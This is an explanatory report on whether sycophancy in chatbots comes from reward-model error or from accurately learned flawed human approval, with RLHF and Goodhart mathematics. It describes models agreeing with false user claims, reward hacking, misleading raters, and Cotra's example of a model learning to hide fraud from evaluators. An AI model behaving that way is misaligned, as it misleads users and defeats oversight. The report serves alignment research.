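# Is sycophancy a reward-model error or an accurate pursuit of flawed human approval?

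## How human approval becomes a training target

A language model is sycophantic when it agrees with, praises or validates a user even though the facts or the user's interests call for correction or qualification. Developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly by asking people which of two answers they prefer. Many researchers trace sycophancy to this practice, but they disagree about what goes wrong. Some think training misjudges what people prefer and then optimizes for the mistaken estimate. Others think training captures human preferences well enough, but the preferences themselves are flawed.

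Suppose a user tells a chatbot that the Great Wall of China is visible from space and asks for a caption for a holiday photograph. The chatbot could call this a wonderful fact and build the caption around it, or it could explain that the wall is not visible from space and offer a caption without the claim. The dispute is about how the agreeing answer could score higher than the correcting one.

### Which agreement counts

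*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, which means validating a claim, a preference or a self-assessment when the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. By this definition, the warm answer is sycophantic because the user is wrong. If the user had said that the Earth orbits the Sun, the warm answer would have been right. A researcher who only counted agreements would still record it as a fault, and a developer who trained against that count would get a model that argues with users who are right.

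Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, distinguish sycophantic from genuine agreement by comparing the user's claim, the model's answer and the true answer. Agreeing with a user who claims that 18 − 12 = 5 is sycophantic, while agreeing with one who claims that it equals 6 is genuine. They keep only questions that the model gets right when nobody suggests an answer, because a model may also repeat a false claim out of ignorance. In the middle layers of one model, Qwen3-30B, a simple linear measure of internal activity separated the two kinds of agreement almost perfectly. Pushing that activity in the sycophantic direction raised sycophantic agreement and left genuine agreement largely unchanged. Most of these tests used arithmetic and simple facts, but the results are evidence against the idea that sycophancy comes from a single, excessive tendency to agree.

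Published measurements do not always separate sycophancy from accepting a valid correction. SycEval, a benchmark in which a challenger disputes the model's first answer, labels a change from right to wrong "regressive" sycophancy and a change from wrong to right "progressive". *FIGS* (2026), which presents a different benchmark, points out that SycEval's overall rate includes both, so accepting a valid correction raises a model's rate. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) focus on regressive changes in *Don't Blame The Preferences* because progressive ones are not clearly errors.

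*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus 5 adopted the position a user endorsed 21% of the time, against 78% for Sonnet 5. Some of Opus 5's apparent resistance to flattery was a general tendency to keep its first answer. When a source described as reliable endorsed the same position, Opus 5 adopted it only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet 5, though on half of the questions the model had started out wrong and the suggestion was right. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) therefore separately measures how often a model drops a right answer under pushback that adds no information and how often it drops a wrong answer once evidence arrives.

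An answer can be sycophantic without containing a false sentence. In an example from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a user asks for the mechanism by which vaccines cause autism. The sycophantic reply refers to various theories and an ongoing debate but omits that the scientific consensus strongly rejects the link. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) does not count politeness, warmth or appropriate empathy as sycophancy unless they crowd out independent judgment. Some cases remain disputed. According to *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), researchers broadly agree that models should not bend their judgments to please a user, but the value of merely social accommodation depends on the context. The Great Wall example is clearly among the undisputed cases.

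### From comparisons to a score

The standard way to train on human preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. First, developers use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train the language model on example responses until it can answer questions in a usable form. They then collect human comparisons of responses and use them to fit a reward model, a second model that scores any response. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score higher.

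A rater sees the two Great Wall answers side by side and picks one. Some interfaces also ask how strongly the rater prefers it, but training usually uses only the choice itself. As Lambert points out, the winner is only better than the other answer on the screen, and both may be wrong. He also counts sycophancy among the raters' own biases, which developers often don't think to cover in their instructions.

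Different datasets use different kinds of raters. On Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, the person who asks the question also votes on the answers. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset comes from crowdworkers who chose between responses as if they had written the request. A voter who believes the story about the wall has an obvious reason to like the answer that agrees, but a crowdworker playing that role may not. Developers also use LLM judges, which are language models prompted to compare responses in place of a person. Lambert says the balance of human and AI comparisons used for the latest models is unknown.

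Say that 60 of 100 raters prefer the agreeing answer. To turn votes into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the score. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. The difference between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 60% means odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and ln 1.5 = 0.405, so the agreeing answer should score 0.405 higher than the correcting one. Only the difference affects the probability, so scores of 0.405 and 0 fit the votes exactly as well as 10.405 and 10.

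In practice developers find the scores by minimizing a loss, −ln sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser)), averaged over all the comparisons. With a 60–40 split and a score difference d, the average loss is

−0.6 ln sigmoid(d) − 0.4 ln sigmoid(−d)

and its slope is sigmoid(d) − 0.6. The slope reaches zero only where sigmoid(d) = 0.6, which is d = 0.405 again. Any larger difference would cost more on the 40 dissenting votes than it gained on the other 60. So with enough data and a flexible enough reward model, a narrow majority among the raters stays a narrow majority in the scores.

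Real reward models fall short of this ideal. Developers have few comparisons for any one prompt, so the model must generalize from other prompts. Human preferences may also fail to fit the formula. If most raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their votes. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that whenever preferences do not fit the formula, the best available scores depend on which responses the developers sampled for comparison.

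### Optimizing against the score

In the last step developers raise the language model's average score, but they charge a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the objective as

average r − (1/β) × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

KL divergence measures how far the new model's distribution of responses has moved from the starting model's. It is the average, over the new model's responses, of the logarithm of each response's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the starting model. The number β sets the optimization pressure, which is how strongly training pushes toward high reward, so a larger β means a weaker KL penalty.

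This problem has an exact solution, in which the new probability of each response is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr). If the Great Wall prompt had only the two answers, training would multiply the odds of agreement by e^(0.405β), which is 1.5^β. Suppose the starting model agrees 20% of the time. After training, it would agree 27% of the time at β = 1, 65% at β = 5, and 94% at β = 10. A 60–40 split among the raters can therefore produce a model that almost always agrees, even though the reward model represents the raters' preferences accurately. Training algorithms only approximate this solution, but they shift the probabilities in the same direction.

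Best-of-N applies pressure without any further training. Developers draw N responses from the model, score them all and return the highest scorer. With the same starting rate of 20%, the chance that at least one response agrees is 1 − 0.8^N, which is 59% for N = 4 and 97% for N = 16. In this two-answer case the size of the score difference does not matter at all. A difference of 0.001 would do as well as 0.405, because selection depends only on rank. (A third method, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. Lambert treats it as another way of solving the same optimization problem.)

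Preference training reweights what the starting model already does, so it may not account for all the sycophancy in a finished chatbot. Yang and colleagues tested three small open models on three benchmarks after each stage of training. On average, the models were about as sycophantic after SFT as at the end of training. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. These results make it harder to blame RLHF alone, but they don't rule out an influence from human approval. Lambert reports that developers now commonly take their SFT examples from stronger models, and those models have typically had preference training of their own.

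### Three rewards and two gaps

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three rewards that loose talk about RLHF runs together:

- R* is the intended target, what developers want responses to achieve.
- R_human is human approval, the judgment people actually give when they rate or compare responses, usually as individuals short of time.
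- R_train is the learned reward, the score that training optimizes.

In their experiment, which found that people approved more wrong answers after RLHF, R* is correctness. For sycophancy, R* must also include serving the user, since a reply can flatter a hopeless business plan without saying anything false. Developers optimize R_train because the alternatives cost too much. R_human would need a person to judge every response during training, and R* would need experts with no time limit.

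The total error in the training signal then splits in two:

R_train − R* = (R_train − R_human) + (R_human − R*)

This equation is an identity, since R_human cancels, but it separates two kinds of error. R_train − R_human is the reward model's error about human approval, including any difference between an LLM judge's verdicts and people's if the judge supplied the comparisons. The proxy-failure view attributes sycophancy to this error. R_human − R* is the error in people's own judgments, measured against the intended target, and an accurate reward model passes it on. Shapira and colleagues hold the flawed-approval view, which traces sycophancy to this second error. They regard it as a feature of human preferences and not as a failure of reward modeling.

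Since only differences between scores mean anything, the split applies to the agreeing answer's score minus the correcting answer's. For R_train, the average of this difference over prompts where the user is wrong is called the reward gap. Suppose that careful experts would prefer the correction nine times in ten, which puts the difference in R* at −2.2. Here are three invented cases, with every entry showing agreement minus correction:

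| Case | R* | R_human | R_train | R_train − R_human | R_human − R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters favor agreement 60–40, accurate reward model | −2.2 | +0.4 | +0.4 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Raters favor correction 60–40, reward model gets the sign wrong | −2.2 | −0.4 | +0.4 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Raters favor agreement 60–40, reward model exaggerates to 80–20 | −2.2 | +0.4 | +1.4 | 1.0 | 2.6 |

The accurate reward model and the one with the wrong sign produce the same R_train. If both were optimized in the same way from the same starting point, they would yield the same chatbot, so testing the chatbot could not distinguish the two cases. Yet a more accurate reward model would fix the sycophancy only in the second case, where raters favor correction, because in the first the reward model is already accurate.

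Comparing the sizes of the two brackets does not settle the question either. Where raters favor correction, their judgment still falls 1.8 short of the experts', more than twice the reward model's error of 0.8. But those raters do narrowly prefer the correction, and the reward model's error reverses that preference by moving the score across zero. Where the reward model exaggerates a real preference for agreement, both gaps push the score toward agreement, and the useful question is how much each one adds.

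Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once it is optimized. Wen and colleagues apply it to human approval, while Lambert warns of over-optimization because the learned reward is at best a proxy. Both are right, because R_train is a proxy for R_human and R_human is a proxy for R*. The law has several variants, but invoking it by name alone does not help much, since the name fits a failure of either proxy. To find out which proxy failed, someone has to ask people what they prefer when the user is wrong, and then check the reward model's scores against their answers.

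## The view that the reward model misreads what people prefer

The proxy-failure view holds that sycophancy usually arises because the reward model mispredicts what people prefer. Even if most people shown the two Great Wall answers would pick the correction, a chatbot trained on their choices could still congratulate the user on a wonderful fact, because the reward model's score is only a prediction of what people would pick. Audits of preference data can test whether people do prefer the correction. If they do, a reward model could mispredict their choices in several ways, some of which explain sycophancy much better than others.

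Most of these errors match a type of Goodhart's law. In his 2017 post *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Scott Garrabrant distinguished four types and illustrated them with basketball. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) added simple models of the types and divided some of them further.

- Regressional Goodhart: selecting for a high score also selects for the error in the score. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-foot man is probably worse than the best player, who may be 6'3".
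- Extremal Goodhart: selection reaches cases unlike the ones in which anybody observed the score to work. The tallest man on record, at 8'11", needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal Goodhart: the score goes with the true value without producing it, so raising the score directly achieves nothing. Practicing basketball does not make anyone taller.
- Adversarial Goodhart: somebody with other aims exploits the measure. Aspiring players lie about their height.

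The proxy-failure view relies mostly on the first three types, because sycophancy does not require an adversary. In each, the score is the learned reward and the "true value" is human approval, whether or not people are right to approve.

### Noise in the score

Random error is the simplest thing that can go wrong. Suppose the score equals the true value plus independent noise that averages zero, and both are normally distributed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the true value to expect at a given score:

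expected true value = average + (score − average) × Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(noise))

If approval has a variance of 1 across the starting model's responses and the noise has a variance of 0.5, the score has a variance of 1.5. Approval accounts for two thirds of that variance and, on average, for two thirds of how far a high-scoring response is above the average score. A response that scores 3 above average therefore has an expected approval of 2 above average. The remaining 1 is noise, because selecting for high scores favors responses with upward errors as well as those with high approval.

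This shrinkage explains why a highly scored response tends to disappoint, but it does not explain sycophancy. One reason is that expected approval keeps rising with the score. At 6 above average, the expected approval is 4, so the shortfall and the approval have both doubled. *Goodhart Taxonomy* calls this the most benign type because the response with the highest score is still the best choice. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that Bayesian reasoning is enough to overcome it. Here that would mean multiplying every deviation from the average by two thirds, which corrects the forecast but does not change the ranking, so best-of-N would return the same responses.

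The other problem is more serious for the view. Noise that has nothing to do with agreement gives a model no reason to agree more. Shapira and colleagues prove that, under the KL-penalized objective, training changes the agreement rate on a prompt by

Cov(A, e^(βr)) / average of e^(βr)

where A is 1 for an agreeing response and 0 for a correcting one, and both the covariance and the average run over the starting model's responses. Now write r as human approval h plus noise z, with z independent of h and A. Then e^(βr) = e^(βh) × e^(βz), and the average of e^(βz) comes out as a factor above and below the line and cancels. The agreement rate ends up exactly where training on human approval itself would have put it. If raters favor the correction 60–40 and the starting model agrees 20% of the time, agreement falls to 3% at β = 5, however noisy the scores. (The average of e^(βz) must be finite,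 which rules out very extreme errors.)

The proxy-failure view needs reward-model error that correlates with agreement, but the error need not be about agreement itself. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five open reward models, four of them near the state of the art, and found stylistic biases that could easily produce this correlation. When they prefixed a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure", the models' accuracy in picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. An older model rewarded long answers. Developers had worked to remove that bias from several newer models but overcorrected, so these models sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one. Corrections often include hedges, and they are usually longer than replies that go along with a false claim. A reward model that penalizes hedging and length would therefore penalize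 corrections too, even if nobody had ever preferred agreement. This is an inference, since Fein and colleagues measured these biases on ordinary questions, not on replies to mistaken users.

Errors can also favor agreement on some prompts and correction on others, so that they cancel on average. Strong optimization makes even these errors harmful. Suppose raters favor correction 60–40 on every prompt, a score difference of −0.4. The reward model adds 1 to that difference on half of the prompts and subtracts 1 on the other half, so the average is still −0.4. At β = 1, a model that started at 20% agreement ends at 18.5%, slightly better than before. At β = 5, it agrees 83% of the time on the first half of the prompts and almost never on the second, or about 42% overall. The overall rate rises because a model that starts at 20% has much more room to increase its agreement than to reduce it.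 This is perhaps the clearest case of what the proxy-failure view describes, since strong optimization doubles the rate of sycophancy even though people prefer correction and the reward model has no average bias toward agreement.

### Agreement that was right in the training data

A reward model could systematically err toward agreement even if its raters care only about accuracy. Much of what users assert may well be true, and when it is, a good answer usually agrees with them, so these raters will prefer it. A model trained on their choices could learn to reward agreement without learning that the user has to be right.

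Suppose the user is right in 90% of the comparisons. Raters prefer agreement 80–20 when the user is right and correction 80–20 when the user is wrong, so their judgment is mostly sound. If the reward model scores agreement without regard to whether the claim is true, it can only fit the overall rate at which agreeing answers win, which is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. It will then give agreement an advantage of ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05 on every prompt. When the user is wrong, the raters' preferences give agreement an advantage of −1.39, so the reward model is off by 2.4 and favors agreement where raters favor correction. More comparisons of the same kind would only make the 74% estimate more precise. In this example, the reward model gets the sign wrong whenever users are right more than half of the time.

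Even a capable reward model can learn such a crude rule, because checking the claim reduces training loss very little when false claims are rare. In the example, learning the condition cuts the average loss from 0.57 to 0.50, but if users were right 99% of the time, the reduction would be less than 0.01. The rule is also partly justified when the model can't tell whether a claim is true, because the user's belief is some evidence for it, as it would be for a person judging the same claim.

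This is causal Goodhart, with the truth of the user's claim as the common cause. When the claim is true, good answers agree with it and raters approve of them, so agreement and approval go together across the dataset. Training can change whether the chatbot agrees, but it cannot make the claim true. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this kind of intervention to a teacher changing grades instead of teaching. *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests that the causal type disappears if one selects among existing cases and does not intervene. Best-of-N is still not safe, because it selects among responses to a single prompt, where the truth of the claim is already fixed. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that once the common cause is fixed, score and goal are no longer correlated, and the case starts to resemble extremal Goodhart.

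Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, built a dataset that associated a phrase of agreement with preferred responses. In every prompt, the user suggested the correct answer to a question but expressed doubt about it. The preferred response opened with "Yes, you are right." in 80% of the pairs, and the rejected response did in the other 20%. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the preferred responses and Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, then trained it against a reward model. When they drew 50 responses to each test prompt, all 50 contained the phrase on 92.67% of the prompts. Penalizing the reward model for scoring responses with and without the phrase differently reduced that figure to 62.64%. Applying the penalty separately to preferred and rejected responses reduced it to 19.78%.

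An association in 80% of the pairs thus led the model to use the phrase almost automatically, and changing only the reward model removed most of this effect. But the user was right every time, so the experiment measured how readily the model used a phrase, not whether it agreed with false claims. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses had also made the phrase a default before any reward model was used. And Wang and colleagues added the association themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how often real data contain one.

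Their diagnosis also supports the proxy-failure view less than it seems to. They attribute sycophancy to "spurious correlations" in reward modeling, and one of their examples is annotators who unintentionally favor responses that flatter them. If annotators choose an answer because it flatters them, the correlation between flattery and their approval is real, and an accurate reward model has to include it. The overgeneralization account applies only if raters rewarded accuracy and the reward model learned to reward agreement instead.

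Reward models trained on ordinary preference data show part of the expected pattern. Fein and colleagues added a suggested answer to the user's message and checked whether the reward model then preferred that answer. They kept only questions where the reward model scored the right answer highest without a suggestion, so an inability to identify the right answer should not explain the errors.

| Reward model | Sides with a user who is wrong | Sides with a user who is right |
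|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

A reward model with a wholly unconditional taste for agreement would have 100% in both columns, and none of the five comes close to that. The four newer ones side with users much more often when the users are right, so they have learned at least some of the condition. But a user's mistaken suggestion still overturned a judgment that AllenAI-Llama-8B had got right in more than half of the cases. (The DeBERTa figures are harder to interpret. On a separate test of school mathematics that model picked right answers no better than chance, so it may have passed the filter on many questions by luck.)

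Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the bias by finding the direction in the reward model's internal activity that corresponds to agreeing with the user and deleting it. The same method had worked for length and hedging, but it failed for agreement because it could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right or doing some other damage. This would be expected if the reward models had learned a single preference for agreement from cases where agreeing was mostly valid. Vennemeyer and colleagues, by contrast, found that sycophantic and genuine agreement were nearly separable in a language model, though a reward model trained on comparisons might well represent them differently. The deletion test does not show where the preference came from. Raters who liked agreement for its own sake could have produced the same result, and Fein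 and colleagues did not ask people to judge these questions.

### Responses unlike the training data

A reward model that is accurate on typical responses can still fail on unusual ones, and optimization pushes toward unusual ones. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two forms of this effect, called extremal Goodhart. Either the model was a simplification that only worked in the range where people collected data, or the relationship being modeled changes outside that range. *Embedded Agency* relates the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and adds that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because the change is sudden.

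Suppose that human approval of a response is x − x²/4, where x is the amount of praise it contains. Approval peaks at x = 2, and at x = 4 people like the praise no better than none. If the responses in the dataset all lie between 0 and 1, a reward model that gives 0.75 for each unit of praise will be off by at most 0.0625 on any of them, and tests on similar data will show only small errors. Raters never saw a response with much more praise, so they never expressed a preference for one. But training a model to maximize this reward keeps pushing x upward, and at x = 4 the reward is 3 while approval is back at zero.

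Gao and colleagues measured this kind of failure in 2022, using models of the GPT-3 generation. Collecting enough human judgments to trace a whole curve would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of responses, then used the results to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. When they optimized a language model against each proxy, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score continued to climb.

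They found that simple formulas fit the gold score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model,

best-of-N: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

where a and b are constants that differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. For best-of-N, the KL divergence itself is log N − (N − 1)/N. They chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the curve up to N = 60,000.

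Setting the slope to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-N, the slope is a − 2bd, so the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b). With a = 1 and b = 0.25, chosen for illustration, the gold score peaks at 1 when d = 2. That is a KL divergence of 4, which takes about 148 samples. By d = 4 the whole gain is lost. For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b·log d, so the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1). With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.7, a KL divergence of 7.4, and the gain is lost by d = 7.4. In the actual experiments, too, reinforcement learning used much more KL than best-of-N, both to improve and to overshoot, so a KL figure from one method is a poor guide to the other.

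Gao and colleagues link the constant a to regressional Goodhart, in which noise makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score from the outset but cannot make it fall. They attribute the fall, which b captures, mainly to extremal Goodhart. In their example, a proxy learns to score longer answers higher and keeps doing so past the point where length helps. The constant b shrank smoothly as the proxies got larger. More comparisons also helped, although below about 2,000 the proxies hardly beat chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. These results support the proxy-failure view because they suggest that the damage depends on the quality of the reward model, and that a better one would permit more optimization before approval starts to fall.

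### When the true value collapses

The distribution of the reward model's error matters as much as its size. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the error is independent of the true value and both have light tails, weakening the KL penalty raises the true value without limit, provided the true value has no ceiling. But if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are more common than under any exponential decay, some models can achieve an arbitrarily high score with almost no KL divergence from the starting model and no gain in true value.

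Suppose the chance that the reward model's error exceeds t is 1/t³. If a chatbot is changed to give responses with errors above 1,000 in 1% of cases, and otherwise behaves as before, its average score rises by at least about 10, while its KL divergence from the original chatbot is only about 0.15. If it instead gives responses with errors above one million once in 100,000 cases, the average score still rises by at least about 10, but the divergence is only 0.0003. If the chance of an error above t were e^(−t), each change would produce a divergence of about 10. So when errors are heavy-tailed, the KL penalty hardly restrains the search for extreme scores, and average approval hardly moves because nearly all responses stay the same. Kwa and colleagues add that this shows only that such models exist. Training might not find them, and they think score and divergence are more likely to grow together.

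El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study how score and goal correlate among the top-scoring options when the score's error is independent of the goal. With normal error, the correlation fades very slowly as selection gets stricter. With power-law error whose tail is thicker than the goal's, it can turn negative, in which case further selection does harm. They offer a rough limit on how strict selection should be in such cases. If score and goal have an overall correlation of 0.9, selection should be no stricter than the top 49%, and even a correlation of 0.99 only allows the top 14%. Best-of-16 keeps roughly the top 6%, which by the same formula requires a correlation of 0.998. Reward models are nowhere near that accurate, so if their errors had such tails, ordinary amounts of selection would be harmful.

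Reward model scores probably don't have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. The smaller model's scores looked approximately normal on random strings of tokens. The larger model's results on random strings were ambiguous, but its scores looked approximately normal on text generated by a language model. They also searched directly for responses with extremely high scores. Giving the best one they found 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of more than 13 and raised the average score by less than 0.03.

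Light-tailed independent error should not produce the fall that Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the error depends on the true value. In their example, the true value is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Responses with true values between −1 and 1 get scores with an error variance of 4, and all others get perfectly accurate scores. The error averages zero at every level of quality, but the very highest scores come almost entirely from middling responses with large positive errors. Under strong selection, the expected true value therefore returns to zero, the average.

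More recent work has examined dependence more closely. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, let a normal error be correlated with a normal goal. The shrinkage factor becomes

(Var(goal) + Cov) / (Var(goal) + Var(error) + 2·Cov)

where Cov is the covariance of goal and error. With variances of 1 and 0.5, a covariance of 0.25 lowers the factor from 0.67 to 0.63, and a covariance of −0.25 raises it to 0.75. The numerator is also the covariance between score and goal. It can only be negative if the score pointed the wrong way from the beginning, and in no case does the expected goal first rise and then fall. So correlation by itself does not account for the curves of 2022, and the dependence must have a less regular form. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct one in which the error follows a power law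 and tends to be largest where the goal is smallest. There the goal doesn't merely return to its starting level but sinks to its minimum. Oddly, it sinks faster when the tail of the error is thinner.

A difference in spread is enough to produce a rise and a fall without any heavy tails. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers problems with right and wrong answers, where a reward model gives right answers a higher average score but wrong answers a wider range of scores. Best-of-N improves accuracy at first. With enough samples, though, the top score tends to belong to a wrong answer. For normal distributions the turn comes at roughly

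N = exp((difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²))

The same reasoning applies when the user is wrong, with corrections taking the place of right answers. Suppose corrections score 1 point higher on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and agreeing responses have a standard deviation of 1.5. The formula gives N = e², or about 7. With a standard deviation of 1.25 for agreeing responses, it gives about 3,000. Under the KL-penalized objective, the result of Shapira and colleagues implies that agreement rises above its starting rate once β exceeds 2 × 1/(1.5² − 1²) = 1.6 in the first case and 3.6 in the second. They warn that a few agreeing responses with extremely high scores can reverse the effect as optimization pressure grows. A developer who checked only the reward gap would find it well below zero and might conclude that training will reduce sycophancy.

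The wider spread is a proxy failure if the reward model scores agreeing responses erratically, perhaps because flattery varies so much in style. But some people may love a few of the agreeing responses, in which case the spread is in human approval itself and the reward model has made no mistake.

The optimization method also matters. Best-of-N can make a response at most N times as likely as it was, so it cannot concentrate on a one-in-a-billion outlier as a KL-penalized model can. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that best-of-N avoids the severe form of catastrophic Goodhart for a broad family of heavy-tailed rewards, whose expected top score grows only as a power of log N. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports that direct preference optimization has similar problems at high KL. It also calls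 an initial gain followed by a decline inevitable for a broad class of methods like best-of-N. That claim is too strong without a condition on the error, because approval keeps rising with N when the error is independent normal noise.

### What a gold model leaves out

The same mathematics applies when human approval is the proxy for the intended target, since a rater's judgment may also be noisy, or reliable only for familiar kinds of answers. The theorems describe how optimization affects a given error, but they do not establish whether it came from people or the reward model.

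The experiments of Gao and colleagues don't settle the matter. They found real reward models going wrong in just the way the proxy-failure view describes, but their design allowed no other result. The gold model both supplied the labels and judged the outcome, so whatever it scored highly counted as good. In the report's notation, R_human and R* were identical by construction. Gao and colleagues name the mismatch between labels and what people actually intend as a further source of overoptimization, and they call its absence from their experiments the main limitation of their work.

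That is a large omission for sycophancy, because the gold model had itself learned from human comparisons. If those comparisons had taught it to score flattery highly, an accurate proxy would have done the same. The language model would then have become more flattering, and its gold score would have gone up.

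## The view that the reward model is accurate and approval is the wrong target

On the flawed-approval view, most raters shown the two Great Wall captions would pick the one that agrees, so a better reward model would only reproduce that preference more accurately.

The view is older than ChatGPT. In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021), the researcher Ajeya Cotra compared developers to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. Some applicants ("saints") want to help, some ("sycophants") will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term, and some ("schemers") have plans of their own. The child can watch the applicants at work but is too young to tell good plans from bad, and may well hire someone whose terrible plan sounds good.

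Developers who train a model on human ratings are in a similar position once the model knows more than the raters do. In one of Cotra's examples, a model that gives financial advice gets high ratings when its customers seem to make a lot of money, so it may learn to put them into Ponzi schemes. If evaluators found out and lowered its ratings, it might become honest, but it might also learn to hide the fraud.

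Cotra describes a model whose goal is approval, but a model can be sycophantic without having goals, because training makes well-rated answers more likely either way. The argument also leaves out that raters' mistakes produce sycophancy only if they favor agreement. Shapira and colleagues work out what kind of bias is enough to produce sycophancy and how optimization affects that bias.

### How a narrow majority becomes a habit

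Training under the KL penalty reweights each response by e^(βr). Let p be the share of the starting model's responses that agree with the user, and let m_agree and m_correct be the averages of e^(βr) over the agreeing and the correcting responses. After training, the agreeing responses have a total weight of p × m_agree, and the correcting ones (1 − p) × m_correct. Dividing the first weight by the sum of both and subtracting p gives

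change in agreement = p(1 − p) × (m_agree − m_correct) / average of e^(βr)

This is the covariance formula from the discussion of noise, written out for responses that either agree with the user or correct them. Agreement rises if and only if m_agree is larger than m_correct.

In the earlier example, 60% of raters prefer agreement and the starting model agrees 20% of the time. At β = 2, m_agree is 1.5² = 2.25, m_correct is 1, and the average of e^(βr) is 0.2 × 2.25 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.25. Agreement therefore rises by 0.16 × 1.25 / 1.25 = 0.16, from 20% to 36%. The table compares this result with those for other majorities and values of β, all with an accurate reward model and a starting rate of 20%.

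| Raters who prefer agreement | β = 2 | β = 5 | β = 10 | β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 3% | 0.4% | about 0% |
| 51% | 21% | 23% | 27% | 93% |
| 60% | 36% | 65% | 94% | about 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.6% | about 100% | about 100% |

The right half of the table is closer to ordinary practice. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, report that developers usually multiply the KL divergence by a number between 0.01 and 0.1. That number is 1/β, so β usually lies between 10 and 100. (The comparison is rough, because it takes the scores to be in log-odds units and training to reach the exact solution.)

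Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case "preference collapse" and show that it can occur even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. They attribute it to the algorithm, which does explain much of the effect here, since a method that matched the raters' preferences exactly would produce agreement 60% of the time, not 94%. But even that method would leave the model endorsing the false claim three times as often as before training. If 60% of raters had favored correction, the same optimization pressure would have nearly eliminated agreement, so the raters determine the direction in which the model moves here, and optimization determines how far.

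The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the starting model almost never agrees, which offers some protection against sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge hardly becomes more sycophantic, but this is true only under moderate optimization. With a 60–40 majority in favor of agreement, a model that starts at 0.1% agreement reaches 0.8% at β = 5 and 77% at β = 20.

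### What the votes have to look like

When β is small, e^(βr) is approximately 1 + βr, and the change in agreement is approximately

β × p(1 − p) × (average score of agreeing responses − average score of correcting responses)

So under weak pressure, sycophancy on a prompt rises if the reward gap is positive and falls if it is negative. The overall change across many prompts depends most on those where the starting model is undecided, because p(1 − p) is largest there.

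Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to the log-odds that a rater picks an agreeing response over a correcting one, averaged over all such pairs. If human preferences fit the Bradley-Terry formula and the reward model has unlimited data and flexibility, the gap is positive exactly when this average is positive.

The proof extends the earlier calculation for a single pair, where the training loss was lowest when the score difference equaled the log-odds of the vote. When preferences fit the formula, one set of scores satisfies this equality for every pair. Averaging over the pairs then shows that the reward gap equals the average log-odds.

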